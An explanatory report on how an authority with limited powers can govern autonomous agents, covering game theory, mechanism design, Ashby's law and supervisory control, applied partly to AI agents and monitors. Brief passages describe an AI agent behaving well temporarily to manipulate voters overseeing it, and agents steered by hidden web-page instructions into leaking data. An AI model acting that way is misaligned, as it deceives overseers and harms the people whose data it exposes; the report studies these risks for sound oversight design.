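# Governing autonomous agents with limited powers of intervention

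## The problem of governing agents one does not control

Many systems consist of agents that make their own choices, such as drivers on a road network, firms in a market, computers that maintain a blockchain, or software agents that act for different companies. Often some party wants the whole system to work well but cannot set what each agent does. It may be able to block certain actions, pay certain agents, direct a few of them, or step in from time to time. The governance of autonomous agents with limited powers of intervention is the study of what such a party can and cannot achieve with such powers. Researchers call the party a designer, leader, mediator, planner, regulator or supervisor, depending on their field. This report calls any such party an "authority".

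*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) illustrates the problem with a warehouse. A designer builds several robots to use and maintain it, and other designers' robots come to fetch equipment. To keep the robots out of each other's way, the designer sets "social laws": traffic rules, and a rule that every robot returns a tool to its storage place after use. All the robots follow these laws at first, and the warehouse runs well. Then a new designer, under pressure from bosses to deliver better performance, builds a robot that ignores the laws and does its own jobs as fast as possible. It saves time by leaving tools wherever it last used them, which causes other robots to fail at their tasks.

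The newcomer profits because everyone else obeys. This does not require a clever robot, only a programmer who cares solely about that robot's results. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that the popular coordination methods of the time (consensus protocols, negotiated deals, organisational structures and social laws) all had this weakness, since each relied on agents sticking to prescribed behaviour.

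Brafman and Tennenholtz borrow from control theory the distinction between events that a system's designer can control and events that the designer cannot, and apply it to agents. A controllable agent runs a program that the designer chooses, and all other agents are uncontrollable. A system with both kinds is a partially controlled multi-agent system, and the design problem is to get acceptable behaviour from all the agents by choosing the behaviour of the controllable ones. Even for controllable agents, the designer controls only the choice of action, so a robot commanded to move forward may still get stuck. Their remedy for the warehouse is to have some of the reliable robots punish rule-breakers.

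Website owners have faced this problem for decades. A robots.txt file lists which pages of a site automated visitors may fetch and how long they should wait between requests. The idea dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022, but, as *terms.txt* (2026) notes, the server does not enforce the file. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) measured how often bots comply. The researchers posted three increasingly strict versions of the file on a busy university site, each for two weeks. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance was 0.62 with a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, 0.31 with a rule confining most bots to one part of the site, and 0.26 with a rule banning most of them from every page. The first figure overstates the rule's effect, since many bots already waited 30 seconds between requests before it was posted.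 Some of the violations may also come from bots using the name of a better-behaved one. Still, compliance seems to fall once a rule starts to hinder what a bot is doing.

### Two roads

Agents can also do badly together even when nobody breaks a rule. The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, and Roughgarden (2007) uses it in *Routing Games* to introduce the theory of selfish traffic. One unit of traffic, made up of a very large number of drivers, has to get from a suburb to a station by one of two roads. The wide road takes one hour however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it.

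This is a game in the technical sense because it has players, a set of strategies for each player (the two roads), and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices (the travel time, which every driver wants to keep low). A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium here has every driver on the narrow road. The trip then takes an hour, just as it would on the wide road, so no driver has a reason to switch. The total delay, summed over all the traffic, is 1.

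If the traffic splits evenly, half the drivers need an hour, as before, and the other half need half an hour, so the average trip takes 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 of an hour. Nobody is worse off than in the equilibrium, and half the drivers are much better off. But the split does not last if drivers choose for themselves, because anyone on the wide road can cut the trip from an hour to about half an hour by switching. Drivers keep switching until the narrow road is as slow as the wide one.

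With a fraction x of the drivers on the narrow road, the total delay is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2. More than half the drivers take the narrow road because each ignores the delay they cause others. One more driver there suffers a delay of x and adds another x to the combined delay of the drivers already on the road, so the trip adds 2x in total. This equals 1, the delay on the wide road, when half the traffic is on the narrow road. But each driver counts only their own delay of x, so drivers keep switching to the narrow road until x is 1.

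The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable cost. Here the cost is total delay, and the ratio is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. The ratio also limits how much any authority could reduce the delay. An authority that could choose every driver's route would cut the total delay by a quarter, and one with less power could not cut it by more.

Roughgarden proves that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in every network where each road's delay has the form ax + b and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. This bound does not hold for steeper delays. If the narrow road takes x⁴ hours instead of x, the price of anarchy is about 2.15, and for x to the power p it grows without bound, roughly like p/ln p. *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2020) reports that empirical studies of real roads find a price of anarchy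 close to 1 in both light and heavy traffic. In such a network even complete control over the drivers would reduce total travel time very little, so it makes sense to measure the loss before asking for powers to reduce it.

The word "worst" in the definition matters when a game has a few large players instead of a crowd, because it may then have several equilibria, some worse than others. Roughgarden gives a network with four players, each of whom can take a direct route or a roundabout one. It is an equilibrium for all four to take their direct routes, with a total travel time of 4, the lowest possible, but it is also an equilibrium for all four to take their roundabout routes, with a total of 10. An authority that got these players onto the direct routes could then stop intervening, since no player would gain by switching alone. On Pigou's two roads, it would have to keep charging a toll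 or routing a share of the traffic, because the drivers drift back when it stops.

### What a mechanism designer takes for granted

Economists have a mature theory, called mechanism design, of how to get good outcomes from self-interested agents. *Mechanism Design* (Maskin, 2007) describes it as the engineering side of economics. The designer starts from the outcome it wants and looks for rules (the mechanism) that will lead self-interested agents to it. The designer's main constraint is typically a lack of information.

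In Maskin's example, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Their preferences depend on which of two states the world is in. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not.

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2 | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
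| 4 | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Asking them for the state does not work, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and will always report state 2, while Bob prefers oil to gas in both and will always report state 1. If the authority tosses a coin to settle the conflict, it gets the right fuel half the time.

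The authority sets up a game in which Alice picks Top or Bottom and Bob simultaneously picks Left or Right. Top and Left gives oil, Top and Right gives coal, Bottom and Left gives nuclear power, and Bottom and Right gives gas. In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice's best reply is Top, so the result is oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does. Bob's best reply is Right, so the result is gas. The authority gets the fuel it wants in both states without knowing the state beforehand.

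But it had the power to write the list of moves and decide what each combination of moves would lead to. Alice and Bob could not do anything that was not on the list, and the chosen fuel really did arrive. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, disputes these assumptions. He rejects the view, held by some economists, that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because no player gains by leaving it. That argument compares an equilibrium strategy only with other "legal" strategies, those that the rules permit, and it presumes some machinery that carries out the prescribed outcomes. Real players can also consider illegal strategies, and Hurwicz calls the game that includes both kinds the "true game". Enforcement succeeds when the illegal strategies in the true game are less attractive than the legal ones. Leaving a tool on the warehouse floor was an illegal strategy in the true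 game, and nothing made it unattractive.

An authority may be unable to write the legal game because the rules existed before it arrived. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study such an authority, which they call an interested party. For instance, a network manager cannot simply change the communication protocols, and a broker cannot change the rules by which an auctioneer sells. An interested party cannot design a new game, forbid a strategy, force anyone's behaviour or make the agents pay. In the example of the two roads, it could neither toll the narrow road nor close it. It does have commitment, the ability to make promises that the agents believe, so it can offer money for particular outcomes if it can observe what the agents do. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies the same restrictions to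 driverless taxis and public transport.

Mechanism designers also usually take as given who the players are. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argue that this assumption is harder to maintain for software agents because their skills are easy to copy. In their simulation, sixteen route-planning providers serve eight customers, and an exact copy is made of each provider's planner. The system has 40 economic participants if the rules treat each copy as a new supplier and 24 if a copy only adds licensed capacity, although the tasks, routes and completion times are the same in both cases. A definition of equilibrium based on what one player can gain by acting alone is therefore of little use until it is decided what counts as one player.

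How closely someone governing AI agents resembles a mechanism designer depends largely on who deploys the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of deployment: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations accept a common set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that runs all the agents is close to Maskin's energy authority. Once its agents deal with other people's, their interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connected agents to one another by design; most used them for internal work that a person or a program could check, or for narrow tasks such as customer queries. However, consumers' own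 agents, which no company's risk department has approved, were starting to use company services. These agents are in much the same position as the newcomer at the warehouse.

### Rational, learning and mechanical agents

The same power can work on one agent and fail on another. A rational agent maximises its expected payoff given what it knows about the game and the other players. A learning agent adjusts its behaviour based on the payoffs it has received, and may not know the game. Brafman and Tennenholtz study both, and contrast them with the physical processes and devices that control theory usually studies. Such a device follows a fixed rule from inputs to actions and has no payoffs to change.

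Suppose an authority announces a toll on the narrow road from Monday. Rational drivers work out the new costs, and some take the wide road on Monday morning. Learning drivers use the narrow road as usual, pay the toll, and change their habits over the following weeks if it lasts long enough for them to notice the difference. A driverless van programmed to always pick the shortest road will keep using the narrow one however high the toll, unless the authority closes the road or gets someone to change the program. Rational and learning agents differ most in how they respond to threats. A believable threat can deter a rational agent even if nobody ever carries it out, but a learning agent has to experience the punishment before it can learn to avoid it.

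Actual systems mix these types. The newcomer's robot in the warehouse may be entirely mechanical, in which case threatening it is pointless. But a threat can work on its designer, who will rewrite the program if doing so is in their interest.

### Several literatures, two questions

No single discipline covers all this. Computer scientists who work on game theory study the price of anarchy, economists study the design of rules, and control theorists study the blocking of events. Control theorists have also developed a theory of incentives. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a leader offers side payments to several independent followers, choosing the payments by anticipating how each follower will plan its own best course of action in response. Principal-agent theory, which comes from economics, is about delegating work to someone whose knowledge or effort one cannot observe.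 Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply it to systems in which one AI agent hands out tasks to others, on the grounds that the others see things the supervisor does not and may have their own goals.

One cannot simply combine the results, because their assumptions differ and are sometimes nearly opposite. For example, Monderer and Tennenholtz's interested party sees every action but cannot change the rules, while the employer in a principal-agent problem writes the contract but cannot see how hard the employee works. Brafman and Tennenholtz thought it was too early to say whether a general theory of partially controlled systems would emerge, and doubted that there were common low-level techniques for designing such systems.

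Two questions nevertheless come up in all of these fields. One is which outcomes an authority can achieve with the powers it has, and at what cost. The other is which events it can prevent whatever the agents do. Even on Pigou's two roads, an authority may be able to prevent an event without being able to achieve a better outcome, or the reverse. If it can only close the narrow road, it can prevent congestion there with certainty, without knowing anything about the drivers. But all the traffic then takes the wide road, and the total delay is still 1. If it can only pay people, a payment worth half an hour to each driver on the wide road makes the even split an equilibrium and reduces the total delay to 3/4. The payments total 1/4, as much as the delay they save. But payments cannot rule anything out, because if the drivers turn out not to care about the money, they will all return to the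 narrow road.

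## What makes an intervention right bounded

An authority that may close the narrow road has a different power from one that may pay drivers to avoid it. We can compare such powers by defining an intervention right as the set of changes an authority may make to the agents' situation, including no change at all. The situation consists of who the agents are, what each can do, what each knows, and what each gets from every combination of actions. The right to close the narrow road has two members, leaving it open and closing it. The right to pay each driver up to half an hour's worth of money has a member for every amount from zero to that limit.

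Researchers in automated planning already work with sets like this. In environment design, which *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) credits to Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009), one party influences an agent's decisions by making as few changes as possible to the agent's environment. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives a formal version in which the designer starts with an environment and a list of available modifications, each with a cost, and weighs the total cost of the modifications chosen against what they achieve. Governance usually needs more than this because an authority may act many times, and the changes it may make at any point can depend on what the agents have done and how much of its power it has already used.

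An intervention right is bounded if it gives its holder less than full control, which is the power to set every agent's action at every moment. By this definition nearly every real power is bounded, so knowing where the bounds lie is more useful than knowing that a right is bounded.

### The limits

The most basic limit is on the instrument, the kind of change an authority may make. It may block actions, as US stock exchanges do when they halt trading. It may pay, as in the example of the two roads. It may direct some of the agents. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) steers a team of learning agents by intervening on one member, whose changed behaviour alters what the others experience. It may punish, for example by taking a deposit from a company whose AI agent does harm. Or it may only advise. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization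 for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an AI agent that loses some of its operators' confidence can lose the right to act on its own but keep the right to analyse and recommend.

The other limits are easiest to see in complete systems. Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* describes one, the US trading halt. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The two shorter halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

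The other system, proposed in *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), would govern a deployed AI agent through its supply of computing power. People affected by the agent spend a special currency for or against letting it run for another period. Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its members' contributions, which favours broad support over wealth. Five supporters who spend 4 each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100, while a single objector who spends 36 has a strength of 36. If the supporters lead by a large enough margin, the company running the agent receives a signed licence for a certain amount of computation, and the chips stop when the licence runs out.

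| Limit | US trading halt | Proposed compute licence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: which agents and actions | all trading in shares and options | one AI agent's computation |
| Size: how large a change | a complete stop | any amount up to a safety ceiling that voters cannot raise |
| Frequency: how often | at most once a day each at 7% and 13% | one decision per licence period |
| Duration: how long | 15 minutes or the rest of the day | until the licence expires or runs out |
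| Feedback: what the authority observes | the share index | which model ran and how much computation it used |
| Trigger: who or what sets it off | a fall in the index | the vote, then the holder of the signing key |
| Commitment: why agents believe it | a rule fixed in advance | chips that enforce the licence, and a deposit paid in advance |

The chips can prove which model ran, but not that it harmed anyone, so Chandra and colleagues need a court-like process, with appeals, to decide when the company loses its deposit. They also point out that whoever holds the signing key has the real authority, whatever the voters want. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes such arrangements by listing the smallest groups that can bring about an outcome. A single key holder who can issue a licence has unilateral power, but if several representatives each hold part of the key, they have to act together.

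Limits on commitment are harder to see than the other limits because they depend on what the agents believe. Suppose the authority on Pigou's roads promises to pay everyone who takes the wide road. Once those drivers have arrived, paying them brings no further benefit that day. Drivers who expect not to be paid will take the narrow road, so the promise fails even though the authority can afford to keep it. Threats have the same weakness, since punishing someone often uses up resources and does not undo the damage. An authority can make itself believable by handing the money to a third party beforehand or by making its response automatic. But an automatic response also goes ahead in unforeseen circumstances where the authority would rather hold back.

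### Requisite variety

An authority with few distinct responses cannot fully counter many distinct problems. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this precise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a game played on a table. A disturbance determines the row, then the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
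|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

In this table the regulator can get outcome *a* every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It could get *b* or *c* every time just as easily.

Now suppose there are 100 disturbances and only five responses, and that giving the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes. At most five disturbances can then end in the same outcome, one for each response, so the 100 disturbances must lead to at least 100/5 = 20 different outcomes. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety: with r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain.

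The minimum depends heavily on the condition about columns. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls to r/(kc), so with k = 4 the 100 disturbances could lead to as few as five outcomes. In logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances, minus the variety of responses, minus log k. Ashby gives the example of a tortoise's shell, which needs no variety of responses because it reduces all sorts of blows and bites to nearly the same harmless result. The law also applies to the number of outcomes, not their quality, so twenty remaining outcomes are no problem if all of them are acceptable.

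Responses are useful only if the regulator knows which one to choose, so Ashby also treats the regulator as a channel of communication. In one exercise, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can together send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million needed for complete regulation. More troops would not help, because the limit is on communication. Ashby also calculated that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly described as total, amounted to "1 man-power", though he said this had yet to be tested.

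*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how a feedback loop's score changes with the share of an instruction's constraints that an AI judge sees. The loop scored −0.120 when the judge saw none of the constraints, +0.042 when it saw 63% of them, and +0.048 when it saw them all. In this test, showing the judge 63% of the constraints gave most of the benefit of showing it all of them.

Timing matters too. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses Ashby's law to argue that a one-off audit cannot be the only oversight of AI agents that keep producing new behaviour, though it notes that this is an application of the law, not a proof. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts how often a system can intervene, and whether its decision-making uses all the power it has, as part of the system's variety.

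### Why not grant full control?

When limited powers leave problems unsolved, the case for granting more power depends on what is preventing a solution.

A right to intervene helps least when the intervener lacks knowledge. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that a central planner cannot have "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half-empty. Statistics lump such details together, so a planner with the power to command every ship would still not know which ones had room.

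The planner could demand fuller reports, but the agents may have reasons to distort them. The power to inspect the agents would be more useful, especially if they are software, because their activity leaves records. Still, Rauba and colleagues list three things that an AI supervisor may not know about its sub-agents: what they have read, how their internal parameters produce their behaviour, and the reasoning behind their answers. Records could fill some of these gaps, but checking everything would use up much of the effort that delegation was supposed to save.

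Hayek's alternative was to let prices carry the information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. The blog Knowledge Problem describes a year-long trial on the Olympic Peninsula in the United States, where electrical devices in more than a hundred households bid for power in a market whose price changed every few minutes. Households on the real-time price saved 27% on their bills and cut peak demand by 15 to 17%, while the local power line stayed within a limit that varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts. Someone had to impose the limit and run the market, though not tell each household what to switch off, so the trial is evidence for a well-chosen limited power and not for having no authority.

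Computation is a separate obstacle, because an authority that knows everything still has to work out what to do. Fifty agents with two actions each have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, more than a thousand trillion. An authority does not always have to check them one by one, but even finding the best routes for a fraction of the traffic is computationally hard in general. More power gives it more options to search, which does not help unless it can also search faster. Better computers and algorithms help, so this obstacle may shrink.

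An authority that knows what to do still fails if it acts too late. Ashby contrasts a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat strikes with a water bath whose thermostat reacts only once the temperature has changed. A stronger heater would not make the thermostat react any sooner. Extra power does help when it lets the authority make the agents wait. A trading halt, for example, gives people time to find out what is going on. But everyone has to wait, including those who were doing nothing wrong, and some processes cannot safely stop halfway.

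An authority's power may also be limited because agents are free to leave. Suppose that running an AI agent under Chandra and colleagues' scheme is worth $10 million to a company, with a 10% chance of harm that would cost the company its deposit. With a deposit of $20 million, the company expects to gain 10 − 0.1 × 20 = $8 million. With a deposit of $120 million, it expects to lose $2 million, so it will stay out and the authority won't be able to govern it. The authority could forbid companies to operate outside the scheme, but it would need power over them there too. To induce companies to stay inside, Chandra and colleagues propose limiting their liability to their deposits if they do and leaving it unlimited if they don't.

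The reply sometimes succeeds against a narrow legal mandate, because a legislature can give a regulator new powers. Chandra and colleagues suggest, as one route, a law requiring certain AI agents to run under their scheme, much as clinical trials run under safety monitoring boards. But a wider mandate is not enough by itself. As *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues, someone must be able to measure and observe the legally relevant condition, and must connect it to a decision and an intervention.

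The danger of capture, by contrast, grows with the authority's power, because whoever takes over or misleads the authority can use all of its powers. Chandra and colleagues consider manipulation of voters by the AI agent the main unsolved problem in their scheme. Voters judge the agent partly by its past behaviour, so an agent could behave well for a while to win their support. Even an honest authority may have aims that differ slightly from those of the people it serves, and that alone can be a reason to limit its powers.

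### Approval, delegation and reward design

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, calculate when it is. In their example, a human wants a strong AI system to choose an action that matches a fact about the world, a number θ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The strong AI can see θ but prefers the action θ + b, where b is its bias. A weaker AI, the monitor, can see b but not θ, and prefers θ + w, where w is its own bias. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the chosen action and the one it prefers. The human decides which of three powers to give the monitor.

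With an approval right, the monitor either lets the strong AI act freely or imposes the action 1/2. The human loses b² if the AI acts freely and 1/12 on average if the monitor imposes the fixed action.

With delegation, the monitor chooses a set of permitted actions and the strong AI picks one of them. The monitor's best choice is usually a cap if the strong AI prefers higher actions than the monitor does, and a floor if it prefers lower ones. If their biases differ by 1/2 or more, the monitor's best choice is to permit only one action.

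With reward design, the monitor attaches a reward or penalty to every action. If it adds −2(b − w)a to the strong AI's payoff for action a, the strong AI maximises −(a − θ − b)² − 2(b − w)a and so chooses θ + w. This is the monitor's preferred action, and the human loses w².

Each power contains the one before it. Approval is delegation with a choice of only two permitted sets. Delegation is reward design in which permitted actions earn zero and all others earn minus infinity. Extra power therefore never hurts the monitor, but it can hurt the human. If the monitor's bias is 0.1, Bergemann and colleagues' formulas give these losses for the human:

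| Monitor's power | Strong AI unbiased | Strong AI's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Delegation | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Reward design | 0.010 | 0.010 |

When the strong AI is unbiased, a monitor with more power uses it to push the actions towards its own preference. When the strong AI has a bias of 0.3, the human is better off if the monitor can correct it. If the human does not know which case applies, approval is best when the chance of a biased AI is below about 9%, delegation between about 9% and 12%, and reward design above that. These thresholds depend on the numbers chosen, and the model assumes that the monitor sees the strong AI's bias perfectly and that everyone acts only once. But the general point that an overseer's preference for more power is no evidence that the people it works for should grant it seems robust.

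### Hard cases

In another example, Bergemann and colleagues come close to showing that an authority with unlimited money has no bounds. Rewards in this example cost nothing and have no upper or lower limit. Each agent reports its type (its preferences and abilities), and the designer scores the report by how well the beliefs of that type predict the other agents' reports. The designer then weights the score heavily enough that no agent gains by lying, cancels out the agents' own preferences among the desired actions, and attaches a reward of minus infinity to every other action. This can produce any behaviour the agents can carry out.

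But a reward of minus infinity amounts to a ban, which someone who can only promise money cannot impose. The designer must also know what each type believes about the others, and different types must have different beliefs. Unlimited payments therefore remove the limit on size but not the limits on instrument and feedback.

A right to stop everything, once, has the widest possible scope and the lowest possible frequency. Ashby's bound does not limit it, because using it produces the same outcome, a stopped system, whatever the disturbance. It can guarantee that outcome if someone uses it in time, but it cannot make a running system work better. It is also hard to use well, because an authority with only one chance will want to save it for a disaster, and agents who realise this can get away with smaller offences. For their own scheme, Chandra and colleagues recommend a pause followed by a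 review instead of an instant kill switch, partly because someone could manipulate the switch.

An outcome can depend entirely on a threat that nobody ever carries out. Bergemann and colleagues show this by giving the monitor a fixed menu of reward schedules, each of which exactly cancels one possible bias of the strong AI. A biased monitor would like to pick a slightly wrong schedule, so that the strong AI ends up with the monitor's bias. To prevent this, every schedule also offers rewards for two extreme actions, far outside the range from 0 to 1, set so that the strong AI is tempted to take one only if the monitor has picked the wrong schedule. That result would be very bad for the monitor, so it picks the right schedule and the strong AI chooses θ. The human's loss is zero, and the human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

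Nobody ever takes the extreme actions, but if the human removed them as useless, the monitor would go back to picking the wrong schedule. The definition of an intervention right therefore has to count the changes an authority may make, not just those it has made. But the arrangement relies on the human's commitment to keep the extreme actions available, and on the strong AI never taking one by mistake.

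An adviser cannot block, pay or punish agents, but advice still counts as an intervention right if it can change what they know or expect. In Roughgarden's network with two equilibria, an adviser needs no other power if it can persuade all four players to expect one another to take the direct routes. On Pigou's roads, telling drivers that an even split would shorten the average trip does not change their choices, since no driver gets there sooner by taking the wide road. If agents already know everything the adviser could tell them, and hearing it would not change what they expect of one another, "no change" is the only member of the right.

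## What a supervisor can prevent by blocking actions

Control theorists have worked out exactly what an authority can achieve when its only power is to block actions. Ramadge and Wonham began the theory in the early 1980s and survey it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). It applies to factories, traffic and computer networks, among other things. They call the authority a supervisor. Wonham, Cai and Rudie explain in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018) that this word was chosen because a "controller" conventionally forces things to happen, while a supervisor only prevents them.

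### Controllable and uncontrollable events

In the basic theory, a system produces events one after another, and only their order matters. A history is the sequence of events so far. Some events are controllable, meaning the supervisor can block them at any time. The others are uncontrollable, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a message. After each event, the supervisor decides which controllable events to block next. One of the remaining possible events may then occur, but the supervisor cannot choose which one or force any of them to occur.

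Suppose an AI agent at a company can request access to customer records. The company's system grants the request unless the supervisor blocks the grant. An agent with access either writes a harmless report or leaks the data. Only the grant is controllable. A single request has five possible histories:

- nothing has happened yet
- request
- request, grant
- request, grant, report
- request, grant, leak

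The goal is for the supervisor to permit all of these except the last. Whether it can depends on a condition that Ramadge and Wonham call controllability. A set of permitted histories is controllable if, after any history in the set, no uncontrollable event that can occur next leads outside the set.

In symbols, let L be the set of all possible histories, K the set of permitted ones, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. K has to include the beginnings of all its histories, since the system cannot get to "request, grant" without passing through "request". Write KΣᵤ for all the sequences that consist of a history in K followed by one uncontrollable event. The condition is then

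KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K.

In the example, "request, grant" is in K and the leak is uncontrollable, so "request, grant, leak" is in KΣᵤ. That sequence is also in L, because it can happen, but it is not in K. The condition therefore fails.

Ramadge and Wonham prove that a supervisor can make the possible histories exactly those in K if and only if K is controllable. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose an uncontrollable event can lead from a permitted history to a forbidden one. To achieve K, a supervisor must allow the permitted history, but it then cannot stop the event.

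The condition is also sufficient. After each permitted history, the supervisor can block exactly those controllable events that would lead outside K. The system starts inside K and stays there, because the supervisor blocks every controllable event that would take it out and the condition ensures that no uncontrollable event does. Every history in K can still occur, because the supervisor never blocks a step from one permitted history to another.

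### The most a supervisor can permit

When the desired set is not controllable, the supervisor has to settle for a smaller set that is, and there is always a largest one. A union of controllable sets of histories is also controllable, because any history in the union belongs to one of the sets, and no uncontrollable event can lead out of that set. The union of all the controllable subsets of the desired set is therefore the largest controllable subset. It is called the supremal controllable sublanguage ("language" is computer scientists' term for a set of sequences). A supervisor that achieves it keeps the system within the desired set and blocks no more than it must.

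We find this set by working backwards from the harm. In the example, we remove "request, grant" because a leak could follow, and we also remove "request, grant, report", which begins with it. "Request" can stay, because a leak can only follow it through a grant, which the supervisor can block. This leaves the empty history and "request", so the supervisor has to refuse every request. If 99 agents in 100 would have written a report, the supervisor blocks 99 harmless uses to prevent one leak. If the supervisor couldn't block the grant either, we would also have to remove "request", and then the empty history. Nothing would be left, so no supervisor could prevent the leak.

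For a system with m states and a desired behaviour that takes n states to describe, the calculation needs at most mn rounds. But m grows very quickly as components are added. Wonham and colleagues point out that ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰, or about ten million, joint states. A separate supervisor for each rule is easier to compute, but the supervisors can then conflict and bring the system to a standstill.

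A supervisor that blocks everything it can is often safe but useless, so designers usually also require that the system can always still finish its task. Ramadge and Wonham call such a system nonblocking. They illustrate it with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms connected by one-way doors. The supervisor can close all but one of the doors. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The best supervisor lets either animal leave first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the other rooms. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse enter only rooms it can return from.

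Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply the theory to an AI agent that prepares a software update, has it tested and approved, and releases it. An incident can freeze all releases at any time, and no update may go live during a freeze. Incidents are uncontrollable, and so is the completion of a release, because the company's servers finish it on their own once the agent has started it. After any start, an incident could therefore begin a freeze and the update could go live during it. The only safe supervisor blocks every start, so the agent never releases anything.

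This is the same problem as in the access example, and Gu and Zhu solve it by changing the system. They split the release into two phases. The servers first prepare the update, which then goes live only after a separate "publish" step that the supervisor can block. The supervisor can therefore let the agent start releases freely and block only publication during a freeze. Similarly, a company that could inspect and block outgoing messages would no longer have to refuse all access to its records.

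Gu and Zhu also ran the calculation for the one-phase release on the assumption that the supervisor could block completion. The calculation then produced a supervisor that allowed releases and appeared safe. On the real servers, that supervisor could not have blocked completion, so it could not have guaranteed safe releases. A correct proof can therefore give false assurance if it rests on a mistake about which events are controllable.

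### When two histories look alike

So far the supervisor has seen every event. Now suppose that some agents, before requesting access, read a web page with hidden instructions to leak data, and that only these agents ever leak. A supervisor that sees what agents read can refuse these agents and grant everyone else's requests. If it has the same power to block but cannot see what they read, it cannot distinguish "request" from "read page, request". It has to make the same decision after both, so it must again refuse everyone to prevent leaks.

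Ramadge and Wonham report that a supervisor that sees only part of what happens can achieve a set of histories if and only if the set is both controllable and observable. Observability is the extra condition that partial sight adds. It requires that whenever two histories in the set look the same to the supervisor and the same event could come next after both, the set allows that event in both cases or excludes it in both.

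However, there may no longer be a single best policy. For example, a rule might forbid a program to send messages after it has read a confidential file. The supervisor can lock the file and can block messages, but it cannot see whether the program has read an unlocked file. It can either keep the file locked and allow messages, or unlock the file and block messages from then on. Each policy permits something the other forbids. A policy that permitted both reading and messaging from the start would also let the program read the file and then send a message.

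Wonham and colleagues describe two ways to restore a single best answer, both of which rule out some permissible behaviour. The older one, normality, in effect requires the supervisor never to block an event it cannot see. In the file example, the supervisor would have to leave the file unlocked and block all messages. A newer condition, relative observability, drops this restriction and is generally more permissive.

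Limited observation can force a supervisor to hold agents back even when it has the power to block many of their actions. In another of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two vehicles share a one-way track with four sections and must never be in the same section at once. The supervisor cannot see one of the movements between sections. Under the normality condition, the vehicle behind has to wait at the station until the one ahead has reached the last section.

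### Safety and liveness

Computer security researchers have asked a similar question about programs that monitor other programs, and their answer depends on the distinction between safety and liveness properties. A safety property is a rule that nothing bad ever happens, such as "no data leaks". Every violation occurs at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can undo it. A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as "every request gets an answer". No finite history can permanently violate a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen. Many practical rules combine the two.

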